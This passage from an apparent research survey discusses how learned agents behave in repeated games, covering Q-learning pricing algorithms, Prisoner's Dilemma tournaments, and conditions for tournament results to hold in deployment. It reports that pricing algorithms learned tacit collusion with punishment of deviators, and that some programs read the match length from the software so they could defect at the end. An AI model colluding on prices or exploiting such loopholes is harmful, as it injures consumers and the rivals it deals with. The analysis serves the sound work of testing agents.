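Q-learning can produce real punishment, however. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a learned rule that charges the joint-profit price after both firms have done so and punishes a deviation for one period, which makes deviating unprofitable. Researchers therefore have to test each learned policy for deterrence rather than infer it from the training method.

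The fall in prices with new partners confirms an earlier result. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that agents returned to competitive prices when they were paired with new partners and could no longer learn. But when each agent could see only its own last price, collusion could survive the change of partner. Such agents cannot be reciprocating, because they cannot respond to a rival's price cut, yet in cross-play alone they would have looked like successful conditional cooperators.

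Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their agents, but let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the agents' extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Few firms could wait that long. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, so these experiments are more useful for deciding how to test agents than for understanding current markets.

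### How rankings change in large tournaments

Tournaments can test a strategy against many opponents, but training can fit the strategy to those opponents. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues trained lookup tables, small neural networks and other kinds of program against a library of known strategies. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm that, in each of 500 generations, kept the 10 best of 40 candidates and varied them to produce new ones.

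Trained strategies took the top 11 places in a tournament of 176. The best averaged 2.955 points a round, compared with 2.857 for the best hand-written strategy, Desired Belief Strategy (DBS), which builds a model of its opponent. The trained strategies never defected first but exploited weaker opponents that did. The tournament was close to a test on the training data, though, because most opponents came from the library used for training.

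When 5% of moves went wrong, DBS came first and two strategies trained with errors came next. The winner of the error-free tournament dropped out of the top 15. DBS did not win at an error rate of 1%, so the success of even a strategy designed for errors may depend on how common they are.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the entrants as well. They ran 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 strategies drawn at random from the library. Some matches had a fixed length, some had errors, some could end after any round, and some had both errors and an uncertain end. The next table ranks five strategies by their typical placing when the chances of an error and of the match ending were at most 10% per round.

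| Strategy | Fixed length | Errors | Uncertain end | Errors and uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5, trained without errors | 1st | 9th | 4th | Below 15th |
| Evolved FSM 16, trained without errors | 2nd | 14th | 1st | Below 15th |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, trained with errors | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |
| DBS, hand-written for errors | 13th | 1st | Below 15th | Below 15th |
| Raider, evolved in earlier research | Below 15th | Below 15th | Below 15th | 1st |

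No strategy came first in more than one kind of tournament. The strategy trained with errors never won but was in the top four every time, which supports training on a wider range of conditions than the agent is likely to meet. The results in the last column are less certain because they cover only 117 tournaments.

Forgiveness was also linked to a larger drop in placing in some settings than in others. Glynatsi and colleagues estimated that strategies that always cooperated after being cheated placed lower than those that never did, by 41% of the field when the game's end was uncertain but only 6% when there were errors. These are correlations from a simple linear model, so they don't prove that changing a strategy's forgiveness would change its rank by that much.

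Tournament winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Glynatsi and colleagues advise designers to adapt their strategies to the population, and suggest that TFT did well historically because copying the opponent keeps its cooperation rate close to the average. But how an agent responds to each partner matters more than how often it cooperates overall, because an agent that matched the average by cooperating at random would give its partners no reason to cooperate.

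The range of conditions alone can decide which strategies do best. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) reported an earlier analysis in which the chance of a match ending after each round ranged from 0 to 100%. Matches therefore lasted less than two rounds on average in half of these tournaments, and constant defection came second overall. When errors could also affect up to 100% of moves, the top strategies ranked highest because of tournaments in which errors reversed most of the players' intended moves. Few real interactions are that short or have that many errors.

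### When a result carries over

A strategy's tournament score is a weighted average:

score of i = Σ wⱼ E(i, j),

where E(i, j) is what strategy i earns against strategy j, and wⱼ is the share of its matches played against j. A result carries over if the payoffs and shares stay roughly the same in deployment, and if people choose agents by this score. For conditional cooperators, this leads to seven conditions that a developer can test.

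The agent must recognise cooperation even when moves are not labelled. To test this, a developer can force the partner to make a harmful move in one trial and an unfamiliar but harmless move in another, with the situation otherwise the same. The agent should retaliate only against the harmful move. The pricing agents would have failed a version of this test, since they responded to price increases in the same way as to price cuts.

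Neither player should know which round is the last. Two programs in the tournaments run by Glynatsi and colleagues read the match length from the software and defected in the last two rounds. Both ranked in the top 15 when the length was fixed, but neither did when the end was uncertain. A developer can test how much an agent depends on this uncertainty by announcing the final round in some games and training exploiters both with and without the announcement. Comparing cooperation round by round will show where it starts to fail.

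Both sides must observe what happened accurately. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) argues that collusion between pricing algorithms relies on firms updating prices at the same time and seeing each other's current price precisely. A suitable test would delay or reverse a known share of one agent's observations without changing the actual moves. This is harder than a test that alters the moves themselves in view of both players, because it lets the players disagree about who defected first.

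The mix of opponents in the tournament should be similar to the mix in the market. With a payoff table, a developer can recalculate average payoffs for different shares of the same policies without running new matches, though new kinds of opponent still require them. In the three-policy example, the alternator wins when the shares are equal. If tit-for-two-tats makes up only 10% and the other two 45% each, GTFT averages 2.69 and the alternator 2.56. A developer should look for the mixes at which the ranking changes and consider whether they could plausibly occur in the market.

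Tournament results carry over only if opponents adapt no faster than the agent's owner can respond. How quickly an exploiter becomes profitable therefore matters, as well as how much it eventually gains. If a rival needs 1,000 games to find a weakness and the owner updates the agent every 10,000 games, the rival can exploit the agent in 90% of games.

For tournament results to carry over, people must also select agents by total payoff. In the tournament run by Harper and colleagues, constant defection won about 162 of its 175 matches, while the strategy with the highest total score won about 48. A company that rewards its negotiators for beating the other side would pick the defector. Rapoport and colleagues also found that TFT's success depends on the criterion for winning and on the payoff values. Developers can rescore the same matches by total payoff, wins and margin over the opponent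 to see whether their choice of agent changes.

The training objective can have a similar effect. When Harper and colleagues trained strategies to take over a population in a Moran process instead of maximising their score, two of the strategies learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets copies recognise each other. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) studies such behaviour. A strategy that cooperates only with its copies may spread well but would negotiate poorly with other companies' agents, a weakness that cross-play with unfamiliar agents would reveal.

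Finally, the players must agree on which outcome counts as cooperation. The tournaments above cannot test this because their payoffs are symmetric and mutual cooperation is the obvious target. A developer needs an asymmetric game and partners trained to seek different fair divisions, as in the contract game of Stastny and colleagues, where agents that cooperated well in social dilemmas often failed to agree. The developer should report how often talks fail separately from how the agents divide the gain when talks succeed, because an agent that often gives way can have the same average payoff as one that bargains hard and often gets no deal.
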